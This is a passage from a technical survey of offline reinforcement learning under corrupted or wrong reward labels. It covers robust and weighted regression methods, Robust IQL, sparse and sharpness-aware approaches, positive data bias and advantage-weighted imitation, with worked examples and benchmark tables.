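where σ is the noise in the rewards. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the corruption term is at best of order dε times powers of H. It matches the lower bound in d and ε but is about H² times larger. For 50 equally common pairs, noiseless rewards, 1% corruption and 10 steps, the term comes to 500 before constants, although no policy can return more than 10. The theorem shows how the damage scales, but it would not reassure anyone about a particular dataset.

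Real datasets seldom cover everything, so the algorithm needs the penalty in step 4. Zhang and colleagues compare the learned policy with any policy that the data cover, which need not be the best one. In a table, the coverage number κ is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a pair and how often the pair occurs in the data. The corruption term becomes roughly

H²d√(κε).

The square root makes the term disproportionately large when corruption is small. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% divides the term by 10, whereas a linear term would be divided by 100. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a better penalty could improve this. In the tabular setting, their penalty is about H√(ε/ν), where ν is the state-action pair's share of the records. An earlier penalty from online learning, Hε/ν, is smaller for common pairs but becomes very large for rare ones.

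In the one-state example, the penalty makes the learner pick A again and score 1 despite the 11 chosen flips. With ε = 0.11 and constants left out, the penalty is about 0.35 for A and 1.05 for B. Subtracting it lowers A's estimate from 0.989 to 0.64 and B's to below zero.

### Why the learner must know how much corruption to expect

The repair required a value for ε. If the learner had assumed clean data, the penalty for corruption would have been zero and the learner would have chosen B. Assuming too much corruption can also lead to the wrong choice. If all the labels were uncorrupted and averaged 0.5 for A and 1 for B, the same penalty would make the learner choose A and receive 0.5 less reward on average than B would give.

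Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this choice when coverage is incomplete. Consider 1,000 records of two actions. The first action occurs 100 times, always with a label of 1, and the second occurs 900 times with an average label of 0.5. The data could be clean, with the first action always giving a reward of 1. The first action could also always give a reward of 0, if an attacker able to corrupt 10% of the records changed all 100 of its labels. An algorithm that finds the best policy on clean data, given enough records, must choose the first action. In the corrupted case, that choice yields 0.5 less reward per step than the second action, and again more records do not help.

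The algorithm does not need to know ε under full coverage. This is consistent with the example, where ε equals the share of the rarest action, so ε/ξ is 1 and the full-coverage guarantee is vacuous.

An online learner can avoid this problem by trying both actions equally often. An attacker with the same 10% budget can then falsify at most 20% of the first action's labels, which raises that action's average to at most 0.2, well below 0.5. In the offline setting, a limit on the corruption has to come from outside the dataset, for example from an audit of a sample of labels.

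### Giving less weight to unusual records

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, keep least squares but change the weight of each record. They also measure corruption by the total size of the errors it introduces into the targets, which they call ζ, rather than by the number of false records. Many tiny errors can therefore add up to less than a few large ones.

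Their starting point is an inequality for ordinary least squares. Let f̄ be the true values, f̂ the fitted ones and ζᵢ the error in target i. Because f̂ fits the observed targets at least as well as f̄ does,

Σ(f̂ − f̄)² ≤ noise + 2Σ(f̂ − f̄)ζᵢ.

If values lie between 0 and 1, the last term can reach 2ζ, so the squared error of the fit can grow in proportion to the corruption. The term is large only if the fit is far off at the corrupted records. That happens most easily at records unlike the rest of the dataset, because few others hold the fit in place there. Ye and colleagues therefore divide each record's squared error by

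σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α),

where α is a setting and the uncertainty uᵢ measures how much two candidate value functions can disagree at record i while agreeing closely on the dataset as a whole.

The uncertainties depend on the weights and the weights on the uncertainties, so the algorithm computes them in rounds. Take a table, where u is about 1/√n for a pair with n records of full weight, and set α = 0.2. A pair with 100 records has u = 0.1 and keeps its full weight. A pair with one record has u = 1, so its weight drops to 1/5. It now counts as only a fifth of a record, which makes it more uncertain, and its weight drops to about 1/11 in the next round and 1/17 in the one after. The procedure stops when no weight changes by more than a factor of two. (These figures leave out a regularisation term.)

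The complete algorithm works backwards through the episode like the one above, but uses weighted regression instead of robust regression and a penalty based on the weighted uncertainty. For linear tasks with a well-explored dataset of n trajectories, the corruption term is of order dζ/n, which is linear in the corruption ζ. Ye and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. If ζ grows no faster than √n, the guarantee is of the same order as on clean data.

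When values are stored in a table, weighting cannot correct a false average, because all records of a state-action pair receive the same weight. B's average in the attacked one-state dataset would still be 1, and only the larger penalty could make A rank above B. Weighting helps more when states share features or a neural network, because it stops a rare false record from distorting the values of other states.

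The theory again requires knowing the total corruption ζ, because the right α is proportional to 1/ζ. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues tuned α instead. They trained ten Q-networks and used the spread of their estimates as the uncertainty. Across a mixture of reward and transition corruption, the weighted algorithm's average return was roughly double that of the same algorithm without weights.

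### Robust IQL

Yang and colleagues built Robust IQL on implicit Q-learning because it already coped better with corruption than most offline methods. They credit this mainly to its weighted imitation step. Its value step also differs from Q-learning. The target is

r + γV(s′),

where V(s′) is a separate estimate of what the better recorded actions in s′ are worth. No maximum runs over actions missing from the dataset, so the learner cannot add extrapolation error to a false label. The false label itself still enters the target and still travels backwards through V.

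Robust IQL makes three changes:

1. It rescales the states, using the mean and standard deviation of all recorded states and next states.
2. It trains several Q-functions on the target above with the Huber loss instead of the squared error.
3. It takes a low quantile of their estimates, and uses this value both to train V and to weight the recorded actions in the policy step.

The Huber loss of an error x is x²/(2δ) when |x| is at most δ and |x| − δ/2 beyond it, where δ is now a chosen threshold. It treats small errors as least squares does, but a record's pull on the fit stops growing once its error exceeds δ. Suppose an action has nine labels of 3 and one of 30. Least squares fits 5.7, while the Huber loss with δ = 1 fits 3.11, because the label of 30 pulls no harder than a label of 4.11 would.

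The Huber loss helps only when false labels are a minority and are outliers. In the one-state example, all labels are 0 or 1, so with δ = 1 no error exceeds the threshold and the attacker's flips have the same effect as before. A misdesigned reward gives every record of a state-action pair the same error, so there are no outliers. The loss can also discard true information. If an action's true reward is 100 once in 100 attempts and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is 1, but with δ = 1 the fitted value is about 0.01. Yang and colleagues prove that Huber regression recovers the right values under heavy-tailed noise, but they assume the noise averages zero, and an attacker's changes may not.

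The paper's own measurements suggest that false rewards are not the main reason to use the Huber loss. It examined the tails of the distribution of 2,048 targets from trained IQL agents. Corrupted next states produced many extreme targets, while corrupted rewards hardly changed the distribution. One likely reason is scale. For a good hopper policy, values at γ = 0.99 can approach 300, so a reward error of up to 30 is relatively small, whereas a wrong next state can replace the entire future value.

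Standard IQL trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate. Yang and colleagues found that IQL with a single Q-function did worse under most kinds of corruption. It did better when next states were corrupted, because repeatedly taking the minimum of two estimates drove the values towards large negative numbers. Robust IQL replaces the minimum with an adjustable quantile over more Q-functions. Suppose five Q-functions estimate 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 for a clean record and 30, 45, 52, 59 and 74 for a corrupted one. Both sets average 52, but the second-lowest estimates are 51 and 45. Using the second-lowest estimate therefore gives the corrupted record a lower value, which reduces its influence on the policy. Most offline methods use such disagreement between Q-functions to penalise actions that are missing from the dataset, but Robust IQL also applies the penalty to recorded actions.

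Disagreement among the Q-functions can reveal corruption that is scattered and inconsistent. But if an attacker falsifies every label of an action in the same way, the Q-functions all learn the same wrong value and don't disagree. Yang and colleagues tested the three changes by removing them one at a time, with states, actions, rewards and next states all partly corrupted. Each removal lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. Because the test combined these kinds of corruption, it doesn't show how much each change contributes when only rewards are wrong.

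### More features than records

Bounds that grow with the number of features, d, are of little use when a learner has more features than records. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) ask whether it helps if only s of the d features matter but the learner does not know which ones. They assume an attacker can corrupt entire trajectories, up to a fraction ε of them.

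When the data cover only one good policy, the usual method of penalising each state-action pair separately fails because the learner has to allow for the worst possible set of relevant features, which can differ from pair to pair. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the penalty grows with the number of ones among ten of them. Any ten features fixed in advance contain five ones on average, but if the ten are chosen separately for each pair, they can nearly always all be ones. Tran and colleagues show that this excess pessimism makes the standard guarantee vacuous, even without corruption.

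Their alternative is an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The critic takes the current policy as given and finds the lowest starting value that is consistent with a robust regression on the data. The actor then shifts probability towards actions that the critic values more. Because the policy is fixed before the evaluation, only its value at the start has to be pessimistic, not the value of every pair. The corruption term is of order

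H³√(κsε),

with no power of d. It requires a regression method that is too slow to run on large problems. A faster regression replaces √ε with the fourth root of ε, which at 1% corruption is 0.32 instead of 0.1. Even then, the critic must solve an optimisation problem with a limit on the number of non-zero weights, and Tran and colleagues know of no efficient way to do that in general.

With full coverage the sparse method is efficient, but its corruption term is not always smaller than that of Zhang and colleagues. The term is proportional to s√ε, compared with √d·ε for the older method, so it is smaller only when d exceeds s²/ε. With 10 relevant features (s) and 1% corruption (ε), the total number of features (d) must exceed 10,000, ignoring constants. The sparse method also has the advantage that the number of records it needs depends on s and only logarithmically on d. The results are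 proved but not tested in experiments.

### Sharpness-aware training

Another recent proposal changes the optimiser and keeps the learning targets the same. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* hypothesises that corrupted data lead training to sharp minima, where a small change in the network's weights greatly increases the loss. In each update, the optimiser first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. Over many updates, this favours weights that can change slightly while the loss stays low.

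The student abstract applies the procedure to the V-network of IQL and Robust IQL. In a preliminary test with corrupted states on halfcheetah, changing only the V-network raised Robust IQL's average score from 26.0 to 29.0, while changing only the policy or only the Q-functions lowered it. The main tests covered 12 combinations of robot and corruption, with three random seeds for each. IQL improved in all 12, while Robust IQL improved on average but got worse in 4.

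None of the tests corrupts only the rewards. The procedure might keep a network from fitting isolated false labels too closely. But it has no obvious way to correct an error shared by every record of an action, because the wrong value can lie in a flat region of the loss as easily as the right one.

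## What the data distribution contributes: good policies from wrong rewards

Robust regression and similar repairs work only when a good share of the reward labels are correct. Li and colleagues trained offline reinforcement learning algorithms that had no protection against corrupted rewards on datasets whose reward labels were all zero, random or negated. Some of the resulting policies performed about as well as those trained on the true rewards, and a few performed better.

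The clearest case is hopper, a one-legged robot. Its true reward is 1 for every step on which it hasn't fallen, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Episodes in the medium dataset last 457 steps on average before the robot falls, and a BC policy lasts 541. ATAC, a pessimistic offline algorithm, lasted 808 steps when trained on the true rewards. With zero, random or negated rewards, it lasted more than 997 of a possible 1,000 steps, and its true score rose from 84.8 to between 91.5 and 94.0. Negated rewards penalise the robot both for staying up and for moving forward, so the reward labels cannot explain the result.

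The policies trained on wrong rewards improved on the recorded behaviour entirely by not falling, and they did not hop faster. When the normalised scores are converted back, the recorded behaviour earns about 3.1 per step and the zero-reward policy about 3.0.

### Staying within the data as a constraint

In the one-state example with 90 records of action A and 10 of action B, fully inverted labels make B look better. If we delete the 10 B records, a learner that assigns actions missing from the data a value below any possible label chooses A regardless of A's labels, and its true score is 1.

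In longer tasks, a policy can leave the data even if it chooses a recorded action at every step. One of those actions may lead to a state from which the dataset contains no continuation, perhaps because the episode was cut off there. A pessimistic value learner assigns such a state a very low value. That value spreads backwards to the actions that lead there, just as a false label would, so the learner avoids them several steps in advance. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data over the long term a "survival instinct". Behavior cloning lacks it because it copies the actions that are common in the current state, regardless of what follows.

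They describe the effect as a constrained optimisation problem. Let μ be the distribution of recorded state-action pairs, and let c(s, a) be 1 for a pair that never occurs under μ and 0 for any other. The problem is to maximise the expected return according to the recorded rewards, subject to

E[c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …] = 0,

which means that the policy never leaves the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem, even though its code contains no such constraint.

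The proof considers all the reward functions that agree with the labels on the dataset and differ elsewhere, so the data cannot be used to tell them apart. Li and colleagues call an algorithm admissible if its policy does nearly as well as any covered policy under every one of these functions whose rewards stay at or above a set minimum. One of these functions subtracts a large penalty at every state-action pair missing from the dataset, so a policy can do well under it only if it almost never visits those pairs.

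The penalty for leaving the data has to be larger than any difference in return that the labels can produce. If labels are between −1 and 1 and an episode lasts H steps, the recorded returns of two policies differ by at most 2H, so a penalty of 2H + 1 is enough in a deterministic task. For a 1,000-step episode, that is 2,001. If outcomes are partly random, the penalty may have to be much larger, because a policy might leave the data in only 1% of episodes and so incur only 1% of the penalty on average.

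Li and colleagues prove admissibility for simplified, tabular versions of several algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI, but not for CQL or IQL. ATAC and PSPI both train a policy against a critic. ATAC's critic fits a value function to the records while minimising the policy's value relative to that of the recorded actions, whereas PSPI's critic minimises the policy's value itself.

### Positive data bias

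A policy that stays within the data can still be bad. The wrong rewards do no harm only if the policies that stay within the data also tend to do well by the true reward, a property that Li and colleagues call positive data bias. Their definition is relative to a class of possible reward labels. As before, J(π) is the expected true return of π, and π* is the best policy. The distribution μ is 1/ε-positively biased if, for every reward function in the class and every policy π that solves the constrained problem to within δ,

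J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε + O(δ).

"To within δ" means that the policy's recorded return is at most δ below the best allowed and that its discounted number of steps outside the data is at most δ. A small ε therefore means a strong bias. In the one-state example, if the labels can be anything, the worst policy within the data always chooses B, so ε = 1. Without the B records, ε = 0 and the bias is infinite.

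The main theorem makes four assumptions, apart from a technical one about how the constrained problem behaves when the constraint is slightly relaxed:

1. The labels lie between −1 and 1.
2. The dataset covers the best policy, so no state-action pair that π* visits is missing from μ.
3. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for the class of labels in question.
4. The learner is sufficiently pessimistic.

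With high probability, the learned policy's shortfall is then at most ε + O(ι), where ι shrinks as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow. The probability that the policy leaves the data is also at most about ι.

The second assumption is called single-policy coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why pessimism makes it sufficient when the rewards are correct. Without pessimism, an action with very few records can look best through random fluctuation, so the dataset must cover every policy. A pessimistic learner lowers its value estimates for such actions, so the dataset needs to cover only one good policy well. Li and colleagues keep this coverage assumption but replace correct rewards with positive bias. They call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because, with this coverage, either correct rewards or positive bias is enough.

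The theorem relies mostly on its third assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It shows that pessimistic learners find policies of the kind the definition describes, but not whether a particular dataset has the bias. The theorem is consistent with the lower bounds under contamination because those bounds hold for worst-case tasks where some policies within the data are poor.

Li and colleagues identify three situations in which the bias exists. In the first, the reward labels differ from the true rewards only by a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, so any dataset that covers the best policy is sufficient.

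The second is data from an optimal policy. A policy that stays within such data does what the optimal policy did, so the bias is infinite for any reward labels. Expert data can therefore protect an offline learner as well as an imitator. If the demonstrator is deterministic but not optimal, ε is the demonstrator's shortfall.

In the third situation, which Li and colleagues call length bias, longer trajectories are closer to optimal. This happens when episodes end early because something has gone wrong, such as a robot falling or a supervisor stepping in. A learner that stays within the data for as long as possible then has to imitate the successful episodes.

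Positive bias in a dataset is distinct from expertise in the policy that collected it. The hopper policy behind the medium dataset usually falls before the episode is half over, but its data have a strong positive bias. Conversely, BC can score 0.9 by imitating a demonstrator who chooses A nine times out of ten, but the occasional B records allow a pessimistic learner to choose B if the labels are inverted.

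The theorem also requires far more pessimism than the robot experiments described below used. At γ = 0.99, its worst-case condition for δ = 0.01 requires the learner to allow for rewards of about −20,000 at missing pairs, although every label lies between −1 and 1. In the experiments, the lowest value that ATAC and PSPI could assign to a whole future was −200 when the labels were zero or random. The theorem explains why the effect can occur, but experiments are needed to test whether practical levels of pessimism produce it.

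### A grid world where cloning fails

Li and colleagues illustrate length bias with a five-by-five grid that contains walls, lava and a key. The agent has 20 steps, and at each one it can move forward, turn left or turn right. It receives a reward of 1 for first reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for any other step before it has the key. After reaching the key, it can stay there without penalty for the rest of the episode.

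The dataset contains 500 episodes. In 100 of them, the agent takes the same optimal route to the key each time. In the other 400, it takes a different route, again the same each time, into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but the successful episodes run for all 20 steps.

BC takes the most common action in each state, walks into the lava and earns −1.19. The pessimistic learner, PEVI, works backwards from the last step, as Robust Least-Squares Value Iteration does, and subtracts β/√n from the estimate for an action with n records in that state at that step. An action with no records gets a value lower than any return possible under the labels.

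PEVI reaches the key and earns 0.92, the best possible return, with true, zero, random and negated rewards alike.

For example, the negated labels give the lava route a return of about 1 and the route to the key about −0.92. Suppose β = 1 and the lava comes at the fourth step. The data contain no action after the lava, so PEVI values the next state at −18 and the lava route at about −17. The data cover the whole route to the key, which PEVI values at about −3 after the uncertainty penalties, so PEVI chooses that route.

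The result depends on where the recording stopped. If the 400 failed episodes had continued for all 20 steps, the data would also have covered the whole lava route, and the negated labels would have led PEVI into the lava.

### Results on the robot datasets

For the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning. They compared ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer, a form of return-conditioned imitation whose policy also takes as input the total reward the trajectory went on to collect. They used 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another benchmark. Each reported score averages 10 random seeds.

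The table compares ATAC's true scores on most of the D4RL datasets with those of BC and the recorded behaviour.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | BC | ATAC, true rewards | ATAC, zero | ATAC, random | ATAC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
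| hopper medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| hopper expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| walker2d medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| walker2d expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
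| halfcheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Most hopper and walker2d datasets have a length bias because an episode ends when the robot falls. The bias is strongest in the medium hopper data, where a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length. On the expert datasets, the wrong reward labels made almost no difference.

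ATAC was much less robust to wrong rewards on the medium-replay datasets for hopper and walker2d. These datasets mix behaviour from different stages of training, up to the medium level, so they contain several ways of staying up, not all of them useful. PSPI, trained on the hopper version with negated rewards, stayed up for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31.0. That score corresponds to a return of about 0.99 per step, roughly the reward for not falling, so the robot can hardly have moved forward. Standing still is the best policy within the data when the rewards penalise speed. In the medium data, the behaviour that lasts longest is hopping forward, and there was no comparable alternative that would score higher under negated rewards.

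Halfcheetah cannot fall, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias. With wrong rewards, the learners mostly did no better than BC. The medium-expert data includes both good and bad running, so learners could do either and stay within the data. ATAC with negated rewards scored 41.0 there, about the level of the medium policy.

With negated rewards, ATAC beat BC on 11 of the 15 datasets, sometimes by less than a point, while IQL beat BC on only four. ATAC trailed BC most on the medium-expert data for walker2d and halfcheetah, by about 30 and 27 points.

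In Meta-World, a scripted controller produced 10 trajectories for each task, and a noisy version of it produced another 100. Li and colleagues ended an episode when the robot succeeded and marked the last state as final, while failures timed out after 500 steps. A marked success counts as staying in the goal state forever, so it is treated as longer than any failure. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of trials with true rewards, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 58% for BC. On bin picking, BC succeeded in 72% of trials and ATAC in 41% even with true rewards, so pessimism did not help on this task. The original Meta-World environment has no end-of-task signal and all its trajectories last 500 steps. Li and colleagues note that such data would not generally have a positive bias.

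They also tested the theorem's second guarantee, that the policy rarely leaves the data. On 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, they deleted every transition that incurred a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest, with the true rewards. ATAC kept within the cost limit on nine datasets, while the best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset did so on seven. However, on tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's costs were up to six times the limit. This protection too requires accurate cost labels, because they determine which transitions are deleted.

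### A measure of data bias

Li and colleagues propose to measure the bias of a dataset by training an algorithm on it with each of the three wrong rewards and taking the worst true score:

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0).

Here J* is an estimate of the best achievable return. If J* is a normalised score of 100, ATAC's results give a value of about 11.8 for the medium hopper data and 1.9 for the medium-replay data. The value is infinite for the expert hopper and walker2d data, where even the worst score was above 100.

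Li and colleagues suggest reporting results with wrong rewards alongside ordinary benchmark scores, to show how much of a method's performance comes from using the rewards. This seems sensible, because a high score on the medium hopper data is no evidence that an algorithm has learned anything from the reward labels.

The measure is less useful as a guide to the danger of wrong labels. It is about 1.7 for both the medium and medium-expert halfcheetah data, yet negated rewards lowered ATAC's score by about 10 points on the first and 50 on the second. The medium data get a low figure mainly because they contain no excellent running, which no labels could have changed. The measure also varies with the algorithm, and computing it requires a simulator with the true reward, which someone worried about corrupted labels may not have.

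### Deleted falls and tuned pessimism

Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the hopper or walker2d robot fell. If a dataset includes falls, a policy can fall and still stay within the data. Falling also ends the episode, and the value from then on is zero. Negated rewards are mostly negative, so the best recorded plan under them would be to fall at once. The main D4RL results therefore come from datasets with the failures already removed, which required an accurate record of when the robot fell, even though the rewards could be wrong.

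They also trained four of the methods on true rewards with the falls deleted, to separate the effect of this deletion from the effect of the labels.

| Dataset | Method | True rewards | True rewards, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d medium | ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| | PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
| | IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
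| | CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| | Decision Transformer | 76.6 | – | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| hopper medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| | CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| | Decision Transformer | 84.0 | – | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

The deletion hardly affected ATAC and PSPI, but CQL collapsed even with true rewards, and IQL lost about half its score on walker2d and 90% on hopper. Li and colleagues suspect that the value estimates become unstable when the data has no record of episodes ending. The low scores of IQL and CQL on these two robots are therefore weak evidence about their sensitivity to wrong labels. Halfcheetah is a fairer test because it has no falls to delete. On its medium-expert data, negating the rewards lowered IQL's score from 94.8 to 37.9 and CQL's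 from 75.2 to 42.4.

The Decision Transformer's performance changed little on most datasets when the rewards were wrong. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it has no pessimism setting and does not explicitly maximise returns.

They tuned the other methods separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, choosing whichever of four settings had the best true score in the simulator. ATAC has a parameter β (unrelated to the one in PEVI) that sets how closely the critic must fit the records, so a smaller β means more pessimism. The best β was 1 or less on 14 of the 15 datasets with negated rewards, and on eight with true rewards. A user who didn't know the rewards were wrong would have no reason to choose the more pessimistic setting, and couldn't check the choice without the true reward. The published scores therefore show what these methods can achieve with well-chosen pessimism,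 and a user's results may be considerably worse.

Tuning on two seeds was also unreliable. PSPI averaged 101.1 during tuning on the medium-expert hopper data with random rewards, but only 58.8 over the 10 new seeds.

### Wider coverage and negative bias

The standard advice to use broad datasets assumes that the rewards are correct. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, recommends collecting more trajectories or using a more exploratory behaviour policy when the data do not cover the best policy well. Adding new behaviour to a dataset loosens the constraint, so the best policy within the data can only improve and the worst can only deteriorate. A learner moves towards the best policy if the labels are correct, but wrong labels may lead it towards the worst.

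ATAC's results on hopper show both effects. With true rewards, it scored 101.5 on the varied medium-replay data and 84.8 on the narrower medium data. With negated rewards, it scored 48.1 on medium-replay and 91.5 on medium. On halfcheetah, mixing medium data into expert data lowered ATAC's score by 2.5 points when the rewards were true and by 52 when they were negated.

Designers who distrust their rewards can remove bad behaviour from the dataset, provided they can recognise it. In the one-state example, deleting the 10 records of action B protects a pessimistic learner however the records of A are labelled. But if B were the better action, a learner confined to the data could not find it after the deletion, even with perfect labels.

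Li and colleagues warn that data may also be biased against what the user wants, so that even correct rewards would not produce the right behaviour. For example, if a recorder switches off whenever a robot succeeds and nobody marks the last state as a goal, successes look like episodes that run out of data, while failures continue to the time limit. A sufficiently pessimistic learner would then avoid success, whatever its reward in the dataset. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about social biases in recorded decisions, which relabelling the data with a different reward would not easily correct.

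### Earlier and later tests

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had independently found that performance on many D4RL tasks hardly depends on the rewards. They wanted to know which benchmarks could test a learned reward function, so they replaced all the rewards with zero or with the dataset's average reward. Their tabulated results use advantage-weighted regression, a form of weighted imitation that reduces to BC when every reward is zero. On the medium hopper data, its policy's return was 1,152 with true rewards, 1,193 with the average reward and 964 with zeros.

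*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the work, states that methods that stay close to expert data will act like the expert regardless of the reward. The published figures are weak evidence for this. On the expert hopper data, the method's return was only 572 with true rewards, compared with 3,234 for the expert, so wrong rewards could not have lowered it by much.

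The maze tasks, however, did depend on the rewards. Their data show a ball travelling between randomly chosen points, while the true task is to reach one fixed target. The data cover almost any movement through the maze, so only the reward can identify the target. On the medium-sized maze, the score fell from 134.6 with true rewards to 30.5 with the average reward and 34.5 with zeros.

A partial retest in *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, June 2025) found much worse results with wrong rewards than the earlier study had. They tested TD3+BC, which maximises estimated value while penalising the squared distance between its action and the recorded one. They replaced the rewards with a constant or with random numbers between −1 and 1. Over 12 D4RL datasets and a video-game task, TD3+BC averaged about 79 with true rewards, 36 with constant rewards and 24 with random ones, while BC averaged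 47. They note that TD3+BC remained competitive with wrong rewards on some datasets, as in the earlier study, but these were a minority.

The disagreement with Li and colleagues is sharpest on expert data. On expert halfcheetah data, TD3+BC fell from 96.2 with true rewards to 10.9 with constant ones, whereas ATAC scored 92.4 with zero rewards. A likely reason is that TD3+BC divides its value term by the average size of the Q-values, to give the term about the same influence in every task. If all the rewards are zero, the correct Q-values are zero too, and the division magnifies the network's small errors. These errors then pull the policy away from the expert's actions. Sestini and colleagues also kept the imitation penalty at its standard setting rather than tuning it for each kind of reward.

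This result is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to sufficiently pessimistic learners. But it shows that an algorithm can explicitly penalize departures from the data and still lose nearly all its performance when trained on expert demonstrations with wrong rewards.

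## Imitation that is weighted, filtered or conditioned by reward

TD3+BC searches for actions with high estimated values, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Another family of methods trains only on recorded actions, as behaviour cloning does, and uses the reward labels to choose which of them to copy. Weighted imitation makes some records count more than others. Filtered cloning removes the records with low returns. Return-conditioned imitation keeps every record but also gives the policy the return that followed as an input. In all three, a false reward harms the policy by making it copy the wrong records.

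### Weighted imitation

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derived the weights from a constrained optimisation problem. The policy should improve on the behaviour policy as much as it can while its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy stays below a limit. Write b(a | s) for the behaviour policy and A(s, a) for the advantage, which is the expected return after taking action a in state s minus the value of the state, V(s). The solution is

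π*(a | s) = b(a | s) exp(βA(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1 and β is a positive number that sets how much the advantages matter. (Peng and colleagues write 1/β where later papers write β.) To fit a neural network to this policy, training maximises the average over the records of

exp(βA(s, a)) log π(a | s).

This is behaviour cloning with a weight on each record. At β = 0, all weights are 1, so the method is plain cloning. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the recorded action with the highest estimated value.

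In the one-state dataset, with 90 records of the good action A and 10 of the bad action B, the value of the state cancels out, so the odds of A against B are the odds in the data, 9 to 1, multiplied by exp(β × (value of A − value of B)). With β = 3 and clean labels, the policy chooses A with probability 0.994. Random flips shrink the gap in value from 1 to 0.4 and lower the probability to 0.968. The attacker's 11 chosen flips put B ahead by 0.011, which barely changes the 9-to-1 odds and gives A a probability of 0.897. A learner that always takes the action with the higher average label scored 0 on the data with these 11 flips. Full inversion divides the 9-to-1 odds by e³, or about 20, and leaves A with a probability of 0.309.

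These figures depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every label has the same effect as doubling β, and under full inversion it would lower the probability of A from 0.309 to 0.022. Halving the labels would raise it to 0.668. A change of units can therefore alter the policy in weighted imitation, though it has no effect on a learner that only compares averages. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that leaving out reward normalisation reduced the total return of IQL, the best-known method of this kind, by 17.2%.

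False rewards can distort reward normalisation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) divides the robots' rewards by the difference between the best and worst returns in the dataset. One very large false reward would increase that difference and shrink all the other rewards, which would push the policy towards plain behavioural cloning.

Exponential weights can also become very large, so implementations cap them. IQL caps them at 100. At β = 3, a record reaches the cap when its advantage is about 1.54, and further inflation of its reward does not increase its weight. This limits the influence of a single false label, but a falsely labelled record can still count as much as 100 records with an advantage of zero.

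Which records a false label affects depends on how the method estimates the advantage. The simplest estimate is the return that followed the recorded action minus an estimate of V(s). A false label then changes the weight of its own record and of earlier records in the same trajectory. However, with this estimate the method exponentiates each noisy return separately, which favours records whose returns were high by chance. With random flips in the one-state dataset, the average weight is proportional to 0.7e³ + 0.3 for A and 0.3e³ + 0.7 for B, so the probability of A is 0.951. Averaging each action's labels before exponentiating gives the 0.968 above. Peng and colleagues mostly used a blend of recorded rewards and estimated values, because it varied less than the raw returns and worked somewhat better.

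### Expectile values in IQL

IQL estimates advantages with a learned Q-function. It fits Q(s, a) to the average of r + γV(s′), and it fits V by minimising the average over the records of

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

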